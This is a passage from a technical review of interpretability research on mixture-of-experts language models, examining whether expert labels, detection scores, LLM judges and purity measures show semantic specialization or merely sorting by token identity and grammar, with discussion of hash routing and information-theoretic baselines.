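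A second model, the "scorer", received the label and 20 new passages. Ten came from the expert's remaining top passages, and ten from passages where other experts in the same layer were active. For each passage, the scorer judged whether the highlighted tokens fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often scored above 0.9.

With ten passages of each kind, an F1 score of 0.8 is a lenient standard. A label can reach it by fitting all ten of the expert's passages and five of the other ten, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. Such a label would also describe half of what the other experts in the layer do.

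The passages are also atypical, since the explainer's examples and the scorer's positive examples all come from the top 40 of 62,500 passages (two million tokens), the most extreme 0.06%. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes a similar weakness in labels for dictionary features. A human check of features that had missed a sentence found that 92% of the labels described the features' strongest examples at least partly. But a label that fit those examples did not reliably describe how the feature behaved on other text. The study covers features rather than experts, but both kinds of label come from the strongest examples.

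A high-scoring label can also be wrong about the kind of specialization. The explainer described OLMoE's layer-9 expert for name fragments as handling names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and the label scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely and found that it responds to letter sequences such as "iy", "az" and "awa". One of the passages it responds to most strongly is an ordinary disclaimer from GuruFocus.com. They conclude that the expert detects character patterns, not meanings. The label still scored well because those letter sequences are common in Asian and African names.

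Some labels failed because the explainer read too much into a few examples. One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE promotes verbs after words like "can" and "to". Because the examples included "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail", the explainer described the expert as predicting verbs of achievement. The scorer then rejected passages with "pull", "call" and "raise", and found only one of the ten correct passages. The test revealed this error because ordinary verbs were common in the expert's other passages. It couldn't reveal the error in the layer-9 expert's label, because the wrong description and the right one match nearly the same text.

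### Experts as task specialists

Herbst and colleagues use the labels to argue that experts are neither specialists in broad domains nor simple processors of tokens. They call them fine-grained task specialists and sort their tasks into four kinds:

| Kind of task | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE, layer 1 | Completes chemical and biological terms from endings such as "-amine" and "-ase" |
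| Syntactic | ERNIE, layer 15 | Continues phrases after "and" or "or" |
| Semantic | OLMoE, layer 4 | Promotes the vocabulary of patents and legal citations |
| Operational | OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX |

In their examples, the experts' tasks vary roughly with layer depth. Early experts assemble words from fragments, middle ones handle syntax, deeper ones supply subject knowledge, and the last ones enforce formatting. Some experts are very narrow, such as a Qwen3 expert for the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

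The view of experts as task specialists fits some late experts well. One closes LaTeX brackets, for example, and neither a domain nor a word list would describe it. But judging by the published labels, a list of tokens would describe many other experts well. More than half of the 64 labels for layer 4 of ERNIE refer to suffixes, mid-word fragments or other parts of words. Even in layer 25, one label covers tokens that start with "ag" or "mag", another the letter "j", and another the capital letter "G" at the start of names. Completing a word that begins with "j" is a task in some sense, but a router that saw only the current token could select an expert for it.

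The wording of the labels is also weak evidence. The explainer is instructed to look at the promoted tokens and give the expert's "computational role" and a "functional description". In the example included with the instructions, an expert that activates on "New" and promotes "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey" is described as a completer of named entities. A model with these instructions will tend to write "predicts" or "completes" whether or not the expert does more than respond to a word.

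Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect. They chose ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 sentences per expert from the label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In the idiom "the elephant in the room", for example, the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They used a linear approximation of the model's final step to estimate how much each expert's output raised the target's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert was not selected in 80% of cases.

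The first-place rankings do support the labels, because the sentences were new and didn't use the explainer's strongest passages. The other two figures are weaker evidence. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so an expert that the router selects will usually be among the top eight contributors. If the router chose 8 of 64 experts at random, a given expert would be absent 87.5% of the time. The 80% on control sentences is slightly lower, so it doesn't show that the experts avoid unrelated text. The method also estimates an expert's contribution instead of removing the expert to see what changes, although Herbst and colleagues present it as causal evidence.

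### The dispute over detection scores

Lasy and colleagues reran this labelling procedure with the original instructions but a different test. Their detection score measures how well a language model can use an expert's description to predict whether the router selects that expert. For each expert, they used 15 passages that contain at least one token routed to it and 85 that contain none. They highlighted the routed tokens in the first group and a similar number of random tokens in the second. They compared the labels with RouterInterp, whose descriptions come from 45 dictionary features per expert, and with a simple lookup that predicts selection if any highlighted token is among the 100 most often routed to the expert.

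| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Word lookup | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

On OLMoE, the labels did worse than the word lookup and little better than always answering yes. About 19% of them scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. The original scores were above 0.8, but they are on a different scale, as Lasy and colleagues point out. The formula for always answering yes gives 0.67 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.26 at $p = 0.15$, so the baseline is 0.41 higher on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

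The same effect applies to useful descriptions. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of an expert's passages and 20% of the others. Its F1 score is 0.86 when the test has equal numbers of each, and 0.59 when it has 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others. Class balance does not explain the whole drop. If the scorer's two error rates stayed the same, a label that scored 0.8 with equal numbers could fall no lower than 0.41 in the new test, but the OLMoE average was 0.305. The rest must come from other changes, including more ordinary passages, different language models and a stricter scorer.

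The original scorer only had to decide whether the highlighted tokens roughly fitted the label. The RouterInterp scorer rates each passage from 0 to 4 and counts 2 or higher as a match. A passage that shares only a word, a phrase or a broad subject with the description gets 1. Lasy and colleagues exclude such passages for two reasons. The same word occurs both where the router selects an expert and where it doesn't, so the word alone can't show whether the expert was selected. Their descriptions are also long and list many unrelated uses, so without the rule almost any passage would match at least one use.

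The rule could also underrate experts that sort by word. If an expert receives every "bank", the right description is the word "bank", and a strict scorer might give a correct match a 1 for lack of context. This doesn't affect the lookup, which makes its predictions without a language model. But the lookup is a crude version of the lexical hypothesis, because common words will appear in the lists of many experts.

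The choice of class balance can change which method scores higher. Lasy and colleagues also tested descriptions based on the passages with the highest router weights, without dictionary features. On gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions averaged 0.30 precision and 0.81 recall, while one version of RouterInterp averaged 0.47 precision and 0.64 recall. RouterInterp scored higher in their test, 0.495 to 0.417. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, the same averages would give about 0.72 for RouterInterp and 0.76 for the simpler descriptions. This conversion is rough because it treats averages over experts as if they came from one expert, but it shows that broad descriptions benefit from a balanced test.

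Neither balance is clearly right. Lasy and colleagues chose 15% because an average expert receives about 12.5% of tokens, but the items in their test are whole passages. A passage of a few dozen tokens will usually contain at least one token routed to any given expert, so most passages of ordinary text would be positive. Reporting recall and the false positive rate separately would avoid the problem, since neither depends on the balance.

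The two methods also describe different things. Herbst and colleagues chose passages where the expert's output was large, and a label based on those passages need not predict every token for which the router selects the expert. This might explain why, on gpt-oss-20b, their labels scored lower (0.383) than descriptions based on router weights (0.417). RouterInterp's descriptions can also be longer, which helps because a label limited to 12 words has to leave out most of what a polysemantic expert receives. The descriptions continue to improve as they grow, though slowly. Going from 25 to 45 features per expert adds about 90 tokens of text and raises the score by only 0.03.

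To check their scorer, Lasy and colleagues had people judge 150 passages for 25 experts. Two people gave the same answer 81% of the time, and a person and the scorer agreed 86% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement lowers these figures to 0.49 and 0.60. The scorer is about as reliable as a person, but people often disagree about whether a passage fits a description.

I think the re-evaluation makes a good case that short labels miss much of what routing depends on, but it doesn't test whether an expert responds to meanings or to words. The negative passages highlight random tokens, so they seldom show the expert's usual words in a context where the router doesn't send them to that expert. If most uses of "bank" in the corpus are financial, the label "financial institutions" could score almost as well as "the word 'bank'" for an expert that receives every "bank".

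### Judging lists of words

Language models can also judge whether an expert's words belong together. Ternovtsii and Bilak did this for 2,041 experts from two of the small models in their comparison of cosine and linear routers, leaving out seven experts that received no tokens. Each judge saw an expert's top ten tokens, ranked by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(t, e) = \log_2 \frac{P(t \mid e)}{P(t)}$$

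By Bayes' rule, this puts an expert's tokens in the same order as vocabulary specialization does. Three language models scored the coherence of each list from 1 to 10, with the list's router and expert hidden.

| Judge | Mean, cosine router | Mean, linear router | Correlation between repeated scorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.32 | 7.20 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6.86 | 6.72 | 0.89 |
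| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.95 | 5.76 | 0.93 |

All three judges scored the cosine router slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. The judges disagreed much more about the scale, with more than a point between the highest and lowest averages. Each judge's scores were consistent, but this doesn't show that any of them were right, and there were no human scores for comparison. The number of words also matters. In a second study of 1,600 experts with 50 tokens each, the judges no longer agreed on which router was better, perhaps because common words diluted the lists.

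Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the judges' scores with two automatic measures. The first was internal cohesion, the average similarity of an expert's top 20 tokens according to a small embedding model. Its correlation with the judges' scores was between −0.05 and −0.14, so it explained less than 2% of their variation, and more cohesive experts tended to score slightly lower, when they should have scored higher. The second measure, vocabulary entropy, had correlations of −0.13 to −0.35. The judges tended to rate experts with a narrower vocabulary as purer, but entropy explained at most about 12% of the variation. The paper also reports "external purity", which it defines in almost the same words as cohesion. Their values for the cosine router are 0.36 and 0.23, so the two measures must differ, but the definitions don't show how.

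Cohesion may have failed because the experts specialize in tokens such as punctuation marks and suffixes, to which an embedding model designed to compare sentences may assign low similarity scores. A judge can recognize commas, brackets and semicolons as punctuation, or "-ing" and "-ed" as suffixes, and give the list a high score. The two methods also used different lists of tokens, which would weaken any correlation.

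The judges also classed 44–54% of the experts as syntactic (including punctuation, suffixes and function words), 18–37% as semantic, and 18–32% as mixed. The proportions were similar for both routers. Ternovtsii and Bilak infer that measures of monosemanticity may overstate how far experts are organized by meaning. That seems right for these models, since a list of suffixes can get as high a purity score as a list of storms.

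The boundary between the categories is blurred. One expert in a larger model from the same study receives "most", "best", "largest", "highest" and "greatest", which are all superlatives but also share a meaning. More importantly, the judges saw words without their sentences. An expert that receives "bank" and "lender" in every context produces the same list as one that receives them only when they mean financial institutions, so some of the 18–37% may be lexical. Conversely, if an expert receives "the" only before financial nouns, a judge would see only a function word. The percentages therefore describe the kinds of words experts receive, but do not reliably estimate how many experts follow meaning.

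### Labels read from output vectors

Zhuo and colleagues label an expert's output using the dictionary features that the expert dominates, rather than the words it receives. They ask a language model to describe a sample of these features, turn the descriptions into a cloud of weighted words, and then ask a language model to label the cloud. They instruct the labelling model to discount words such as "name" and "value", which are frequent for many experts. They also tell it that a few experts have several unrelated themes, which allows for polysemantic experts more explicitly than asking for one short sentence does.

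Some architectures make the output simpler to read. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models on Wikipedia text with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert is rank-1, which means that it has a single neuron:

$$E_e(h) = \text{Swish}(v_e \cdot h)\, u_e$$

The vector $v_e$ determines what the expert detects, and $u_e$ determines what it writes. The output always lies along $u_e$, so multiplying $u_e$ by the model's output matrix gives one fixed ranking of the words that the expert promotes. This method needs no example passages, so an unusual sample can't affect the label.

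Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts monosemantic by construction, but when they inspected the top ten words of all 8,192 experts, they judged only about 15% to be clearly monosemantic, meaning that all ten words belonged to one category. They classed another 8% as functional, such as experts that detect verb stems and promote suffixes. About 12% collected very common tokens and formatting fragments, and the remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic. Automatic clustering of the experts' words also left 73.5% outside any cluster. The top ten words of an expert with a single direction can therefore be as unrelated as those of a larger expert, as one would expect if the model uses superposition across experts.

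The 15% is a rough figure, because it comes from manual inspection and the paper doesn't report how well raters agreed. Ten words are also a tiny part of the vocabulary each vector affects, and a looser standard would count more experts as coherent. The examples of coherent experts include ones for European capitals, medical problems ("pain", "disease", "surgery"), number words, and connectives such as "Moreover" and "Furthermore". As in the judge study, a category of words counts as monosemantic if its members share either a meaning or a grammatical role.

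An output label doesn't show which tokens reach the expert either. For 62.3% of the experts, the vectors $v_e$ and $u_e$ are nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine below 0.2. The words an expert promotes may therefore have little in common with the words that activate it. Ternovtsii and Bilak changed the model's predictions by steering some of the labelled experts, which supports the output labels for those experts. These experiments don't show whether the router selects an expert for "before" and "after" because of the current word, its grammatical role or the meaning of the sentence.

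## Why an expert that sorts words can look monosemantic

A token-only router sends each token to the expert that a fixed table lists for its ID, regardless of the rest of the sentence. This makes it a useful control for the measures in the preceding sections. If a token-only router can reach a given score, that score alone is not evidence that experts respond to meaning in context.

### Domain specialization from word frequencies

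Let $T$ be the token ID, $E$ the expert and $D$ the domain of the text. The information that word and expert together give about the domain splits up in two ways:

$$I(T,E;D) = I(T;D) + I(E;D \mid T) = I(E;D) + I(T;D \mid E)$$

With a token-only router, anyone who knows the word also knows the expert, so $I(E;D \mid T) = 0$. It follows that

$$I(E;D) = I(T;D) - I(T;D \mid E) \leq I(T;D).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing a variable cannot add information about another variable. The experts therefore carry no more information about the domain than the words do, but the words may carry a lot. The subtracted term is the information lost when several words share an expert. It is zero if all the words assigned to each expert have the same mix of domains, so a table that groups typical code words together and typical recipe words together loses very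 little. The same argument applies to layers that select several experts, because the set of selected experts is still a function of the token ID.

Suppose code consists of 60% "{" and 40% "the", recipes consist of 60% "salt" and 40% "the", and a corpus contains equal amounts of both. The uncertainty about a token's domain is then 1 bit. If each word has its own expert, the "{" and "salt" experts each identify the domain, while the "the" expert, which handles 40% of the tokens, leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. On average, knowing the expert therefore removes 0.6 bits. But if the token is already known, knowing the expert removes no further uncertainty, because each word always goes to the same expert.

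The table compares this router with two other token-only routers and a fourth that sends code to one expert and recipes to another, regardless of the word. All values are in bits.

| Router | Information about domain | The same, given token ID | Information about token ID | Entropy of expert choice | Average vocabulary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per word | 0.60 | 0 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 |
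| "{" with "the"; "salt" alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| "{" with "salt"; "the" alone | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| By domain | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The router with one expert per word also does well on the other domain scores. Its "{" expert receives 60% of all code and no recipes, which gives it a label entropy of zero and the highest possible preference for code. Two of its three experts meet the rule that Park and colleagues used to assign Monet's experts to subjects. The router also scores 0.83 out of 1 on routing purity, the measure from the eight-language testbed.

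Published claims of specialization often rest on such scores. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) plots each expert as a point in a triangle whose corners represent three domains. The experts lie near the center after ordinary training and closer to the corners after training with the paper's method. The paper presents this as confirmation that they have become functionally specialized. But an expert that received only "{" would also lie exactly in a corner. Training that rewards different routing for different domains can succeed partly by sorting the words whose frequencies differ most between domains, and the plots can't show how much of the change comes from this sorting.

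*Elastic MoE* (2025) reports mutual information between expert selection and three sets of test problems, on mathematics, common sense and code. A new training method raises it from 0.0473 to 0.0630, and the paper interprets higher values as a sign that experts have distinct functional roles. A small amount of word sorting would be enough to produce such values. Suppose the three sets are equally large, the units are bits, and one token ID makes up 12% of the code but does not occur in the other two sets. A single expert that received only this token would then yield 0.066 bits.

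*What Gets Activated* (2026) used entropy to identify "domain experts" and listed the tokens associated with them. The list for general exam questions includes "revolution" and "treaty", and the one for mathematics includes "percent" and "multiple". An expert that only sorted words would produce lists like these, but so would an expert that handled history as a subject, since historical texts contain the word "treaty".

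### The other measures

As noted earlier, a token-only router's mutual information with the token ID is $H(E)$, the highest possible given how often it uses each expert. Its average vocabulary entropy is also the lowest possible. Both results hold whether or not the words in an expert have anything in common. In the third row of the table, "{" and "salt" share an expert with no discernible subject, yet both measures are at their limits. In a more realistic case, token IDs have an entropy of 10 bits and a layer sends each token to one of 64 equally used experts. Every token-only router then has an average vocabulary entropy of 4 bits, even if it assigns words at random.

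Evidence from recovering words from routing has the same weakness. Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed input tokens from expert selections with 91.2% accuracy, and *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) cites this result as confirmation that routing carries rich semantic content. But a router that used only the token ID could also allow perfect reconstruction. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, so a single layer could give every token ID its own combination. High accuracy shows that routing preserves the word's identity, but not whether it contains any other information.

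The routing score of Herbst and colleagues counts clusters of related tokens instead of token IDs, but it still can't separate the two meanings of "bank", because they form the clusters from the model's output matrix, which has only one vector per token ID. Their random baseline corrects for small samples, but not for a router that always sends a given word to the same experts.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose 50,000 equally common token IDs form 5,000 clusters of ten, and a table assigns each ID at random to 8 of 64 experts, the same numbers as in OLMoE. Each expert would receive no tokens from about a quarter of the clusters, and its divergence from the layer's average would be about 0.18. That equals the score of OLMoE's expert for name fragments and exceeds those of its late experts for LaTeX brackets and role-playing games. Real word frequencies are uneven, which would probably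 raise the figure. Comparing experts' scores with those from random tables of words, as well as random draws of tokens, would show whether the router groups related words more than chance would.

If a dictionary contains a feature for each word, one active feature per token predicts every selection by this router, and the cluster count reflects only whether an expert's words are related. The method of Lasy and colleagues includes a partial safeguard. For each feature, the language model that writes the description receives passages where the feature is active, some in which the router selects the expert and some for comparison in which it doesn't. If the router were token-only and the feature marked every occurrence of one word, there would be no comparison passages. Reporting how often they are missing would be a simple check for word sorting, although they would also be missing for a feature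 that represents a meaning and always leads to the same expert.

Word sorting can also raise scores on single-neuron probes for parts of speech, but for a different reason. In a dense network, a neuron that detects determiners has to respond to "the", "a", "every" and "these". Once a router has divided the vocabulary among experts, one expert may receive "the" and no other determiner. A neuron in that expert can then get a perfect score for the whole class by responding to one word. Herbst and colleagues kept only the best expert for each concept, which would select such a neuron.

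Judges who see lists of tokens have even less information. Ye and colleagues give an extreme example, in which they clustered tokens by the part of the hidden state that the router cannot use. The clusters were coherent only because they repeated the same token, with an average of 1.1 different token IDs in ten samples. They call this coherence trivial, but a judge rating the unity of such a list would have no reason to mark it down.

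They found more interesting groups among tokens that follow the same expert path. One contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning. This rules out sorting by spelling, but a learned table of token IDs could still assign translations to the same experts. The colon is better evidence of sensitivity to context, because it takes different paths when it serves different functions, which such a table could not produce.

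A token-only router scores poorly on several measures if its experts receive many unrelated words. Judges find no theme, the features scatter over many clusters, a label of a dozen words covers little of the input, and the expert's mix of domains approaches that of the corpus. A router that divides 50,000 token IDs among 64 experts gives each expert about 780 on average, so how coherent an expert looks depends on which words the router groups together. An ordinary linear router tends to group related words because similar hidden states get similar scores. If such a router relied mainly on the current word, its experts would look more coherent than those of a router that assigned words at random.

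### Hash routing

Token-only routers also exist in practice. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the learned router with a hash function, a fixed rule that maps each token ID to one expert. The simplest version assigns IDs at random before training. A balanced version assigns them from most to least frequent, giving each to the expert with the lightest load so far. Neither version has trainable parameters or needs a load-balancing loss.

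The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, for the balanced version, Switch and a dense model. Switch is a learned router that selects one expert per token based on the hidden state. The dense model performs about as much computation per token as the other two. The two WikiText rows can't be compared with each other because their vocabularies differ.

| Text and layout | Dense | Switch | Hash |
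|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one layer of 64 experts | 24.90 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit, one layer of 128 experts | 24.90 | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit, five layers of 16 experts | 24.90 | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| General English text, one layer of 64 experts | 28.85 | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| WikiText-103, 8,008 token IDs, one layer of 16 experts | 12.58 | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| WikiText-103, 267,739 token IDs, one layer of 16 experts | 33.09 | 31.76 | 32.32 |

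Hashing beat Switch in four of the six settings. It lost in the setting with five sparse layers of 16 experts, where Switch had a well-chosen balancing coefficient, and in the one with the very large vocabulary. In models with 4.5 billion parameters, hashing also outperformed BASE, another learned router, throughout training and completed about 11% more training steps per second.

The current word was the best available basis for hashing. With one layer of 64 experts on Reddit, hashing the previous word gave a perplexity of 24.16, and hashing the current and previous words together gave 24.19. Hashing the position in the text did no better than the dense model. Roller and colleagues also trained a version of Switch that learns its routing from the token ID alone, which lowered perplexity from ordinary Switch's 23.65 to 23.43. They suspect hidden states are a poor basis for routing because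 those states are biased toward the model's own predictions.

"Hash Layers for Large Sparse Models" grouped words with similar embeddings and gave each group its own expert, which should produce the most coherent lists of words. Perplexity was 23.90, compared with 23.22 when words were assigned to experts at random and 23.17 when each group of similar words was spread over all the experts. The paper's explanation is that a model needs its extra capacity to distinguish similar words, so these should go to different experts. In this setting, at least, the experts that would have looked most monosemantic gave the worst perplexity of the three.

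The comparison is from 2021 and mostly involves models with a single sparse layer and one expert per token. It doesn't show that hashing would match the routers of current models, and Roller and colleagues thought their results might mean that no router of the time worked particularly well. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter model whose first three mixture-of-experts layers still route by a hash of the token ID. In those layers, 6 of 384 experts process each token, along with an expert shared by all tokens. Any domain specialization in the routing in these layers comes from word frequencies, because $I(E;D \mid T)$ is exactly zero for every corpus and every set of labels.

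This applies only to selection. A hash layer's experts still receive the full hidden state, so what they compute can depend on context.

### Sorting by grammar

The same argument applies to parts of speech. If a router uses only a token's grammatical tag $G$, then $I(E;D \mid G) = 0$ and $I(E;D) \leq I(G;D)$. Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of code and fiction, and symbols make up half the tokens in code and 10% of those in fiction. If a router sends symbols to one expert and everything else to another, knowing which expert it chose removes 0.15 bits of uncertainty about the domain, although the router doesn't distinguish individual words or subjects.

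Conditioning on the token ID does not correct for this, because one word can have several tags. Suppose "salt" occurs equally often in chemistry texts and in recipes. In chemistry it is always a noun, but in recipes it is a verb half the time, as in "salt the water". For occurrences of "salt", a router that separates nouns from verbs then removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the domain. Conditioning on both the word and its tag, $I(E;D \mid T, G)$, reduces this value to zero.

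### Whether a word counts as a concept

An expert that handles a single word can be monosemantic, because a dictionary feature may stand for a word, and the expert meets the definition if one such feature explains every selection. "Monosemantic" on its own is therefore a weaker description than it sounds. If the router is token-only, someone who inspects its selections to find out how the model has processed a sentence could learn as much by reading the words.

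A router that sees only the token can still sort words by meaning, so not everything it does is superficial. If it sends "brother", "daughter" and "father" to one expert, it reflects knowledge about families that a random assignment of words would not, even though it ignores context. For the same reason, conditional mutual information can be too strict. The router in the last row of the first table follows the domain perfectly, but its score falls from 1 bit to 0.4 bits once the token is given. The words also carry the other 0.6 bits of information, and we can't tell from the calculation whether the router relied on the words or on something else that correlated with them.

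No router could have scored higher than 0.4 on that corpus, because the score cannot exceed $H(D \mid T)$, the uncertainty about the domain that remains once the word is known. Dividing by this maximum gives the router a score of 1. The maximum can also be zero. *MoLora* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) describes multimodal models that use separate ranges of token IDs for text, images, audio and video. A router that compares the ID with the boundaries of these ranges can send every token to a network for the right kind of data. Its conditional score is zero, but so is every other router's, because the ID already determines the kind of data. Shah and Wagle note that such a rule fails when domains share tokens, as when the word "function" appears with the same ID in code, mathematics, creative writing and technical documentation. Only shared words like this one can contribute to a conditional score.

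Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison of important neurons using only token IDs that appeared in every domain. In OLMoE, samples from the same domain originally shared 50.7 percentage points more of these neurons than samples from different domains. With only the shared tokens, the gap was 37.4 points, or 73.9% of the original. This is good evidence that differences in vocabulary don't explain most of the neurons' domain dependence on these tokens. But only eight token IDs qualified, covering 10.7% of positions, so they may not represent the rest of the vocabulary. The result is also weak evidence about the router, because neurons behind a router that used only token identity could respond to context in the same way.

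### Explanations for a positive conditional score

A conditional score above zero rules out a token-only router, but not other simple ones. The router could be responding to grammar, as in the "salt" example, or to the neighboring word. Roller and colleagues tested a router that hashes the current and previous words. With 64 experts and random assignment, such a router would send "river bank" and "central bank" to different experts 63 times out of 64 without representing either meaning. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that 86% of the experts differed between two such uses of "bank" in one of their models, and concluded that routing is genuinely semantic. Their result excludes a token-only router, but a random table of word pairs would produce a difference at least as large.

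The result also depends on which word one holds fixed. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) samples 64 solutions to each problem and compares routing at points where the model produces the same token. It records the experts that were active while the model predicted that token, when the router's input was the previous token. The previous tokens may differ, so even a router that uses only its input token could route differently at these points. Holding the input word fixed causes the reverse problem for late-layer experts that sort by the predicted word. For example, an expert that receives "the" only before "bank" can get a positive score for finance without separating the two meanings of "bank". Holding both words fixed would address this, but it leaves far fewer occurrences of each combination.

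Conditional scores tend to be too high when a word occurs only a few times. For a single expert and a yes-or-no label, the estimate from $n$ occurrences of a word averages roughly $1/(2n \ln 2)$ bits even when selection and label are unrelated. With ten occurrences that is about 0.07 bits, more than the whole mutual information reported in *Elastic MoE*. An average over thousands of rare words could therefore make an expert look sensitive to context when it isn't. A shuffled baseline helps here too, if researchers shuffle the labels only among occurrences of the same word. Subtracting this baseline removes most of the inflation but keeps any contribution from grammar and neighboring words.

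## How much of routing words and syntax explain

Researchers have measured in several ways how closely trained routers resemble a token-only router. *OpenMoE* (2024), one of the first papers to study this in detail, concludes that routing depends mostly on the token ID and very little on context.

OpenMoE's routers select 2 of 32 experts per token. Its developers sorted text in six ways and plotted which experts received it, usually in the third mixture-of-experts layer.

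| Text sorted by | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Subsets of RedPajama, a training corpus | Nearly even use; expert 21 slightly favors code and expert 10 books |
| Programming language | Assembly, Blitzmax, Java, Python | No clear preferences |
| Natural language | TED talks in 12 languages | Clear preferences; Japanese and Korean share expert 14 |
| Task | MT-Bench, a set of test conversations | Some preferences, mainly for mathematics |
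| Position in the text | Token positions | Some preferences; neighboring positions favor similar experts |
| Token ID | "ed", "an" and a few others | Each goes mostly to a few experts |

The developers use the last row to explain several of the others. Different languages mostly have different token IDs, and mathematics contains many special symbols, so a router that sorts tokens by ID will also appear to sort them by language and task. The developers call this sorting by token ID "context-independent specialization".

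The plots are good evidence that the token ID matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that context doesn't matter. A router that selects two experts using only the token ID would send every "ed" to the same two. If "ed" goes to four or five experts, something else must also affect the choice, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens. "Ed" is also a weak example because it usually marks the past tense, as in "preferred", so a router that follows grammar would treat it consistently too. "An" is more convincing because it can be an article or the start of "another".

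As a broader check, the developers computed how unevenly each token ID with more than 128 occurrences was spread over the experts. Token IDs were spread more unevenly than positions. But this comparison favors token IDs, because each position contains many different words, whose uneven routing averages out.

The preferences also formed early. OpenMoE saved a checkpoint every 200 billion tokens, and the experts that received "ed" and "an" were almost the same at each one, even though the share of code in the training data was sharply reduced and the training objective changed during training. OpenMoE suggests that one could remove the trainable router after the first phase of training, which would leave something close to the hash routing of Roller and colleagues.

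### Mixtral and the evidence for syntax

A few weeks earlier, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) had reported a somewhat different pattern in *Mixtral of Experts*. They compared routing on subsets of the Pile in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers. The distribution over the eight experts was very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only synthetic mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution.

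Jiang and colleagues conclude that the router shows some syntactic behavior. Their evidence is a few passages with tokens colored by expert, in which "self" in Python code and "Question" in English often go through one expert, and indentation in code always goes to the same experts. But these are particular strings, and a router that sorted token IDs would treat them the same way, so the examples don't separate syntax from word identity.

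If assignments were random, two consecutive tokens would have the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. Across eight subsets of the Pile, they had the same one 14–15% of the time in the first layer, 24–28% in the middle layer and 20–26% in the last.

The first-layer figures are about what one would expect if routing depended only on the current word, since neighboring words usually differ. In the middle layer, routing by the current word alone could reach twice the random rate only if words that tend to follow one another also shared experts, or if the router used a few experts far more than the rest. It seems more likely that the router responds to something neighboring tokens have in common, such as the phrase or the subject.

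### Part of speech from expert paths

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested for syntax more systematically. They ran 5,000 English sentences from OntoNotes, a grammatically annotated corpus, through six models. This gave about 116,000 tokens. They labeled each token with its word's part of speech, so both pieces of "humanities" counted as nouns. They also recorded the experts selected for each token across all layers (its expert path), then trained a small neural network to predict the part of speech from that path alone.

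They also computed a specialization score for each part of speech in each layer. The score is the share of that part of speech's expert selections that went to the $k$ experts receiving the most of its tokens, where $k$ is the number of experts the router selects per token. The last column of the table is the average divergence between an expert's mix of parts of speech and the mix in the corpus.

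| Model | Experts selected | Accuracy from the path | Specialization score | Score under uniform routing | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 0.86 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.21 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.84 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.23 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 0.89 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 of 64 | 0.80 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.60 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 0.82 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.73 |
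| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.75 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.53 |

Paths clearly contain information about grammar. But Antoine and colleagues also report that guessing each word form's most common part of speech is right 91% of the time, more often than predictions from any model's paths. As they point out, the network making those predictions sees only expert numbers and never the word, but a path can still reveal the word. If a token-only router gave each word its own path, the network could learn that the path for "the" indicates a determiner, and it could reach about 91% accuracy even though the router had no information about grammar. Accuracy on words with several possible parts of speech, such as "bank", would be more informative, but the paper reports only overall results.

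The accuracies are also hard to compare between models. Antoine and colleagues gave the network each path as a list of expert numbers. Expert 7 is no more similar to expert 8 than to expert 50, but a network that receives the numbers as quantities has to learn this. The task probably gets harder with more experts, and the three models with 60 or 64 experts have the lowest accuracies. OLMoE also has the fewest layers, so its low accuracy is weak evidence that its routers are less sensitive to grammar.

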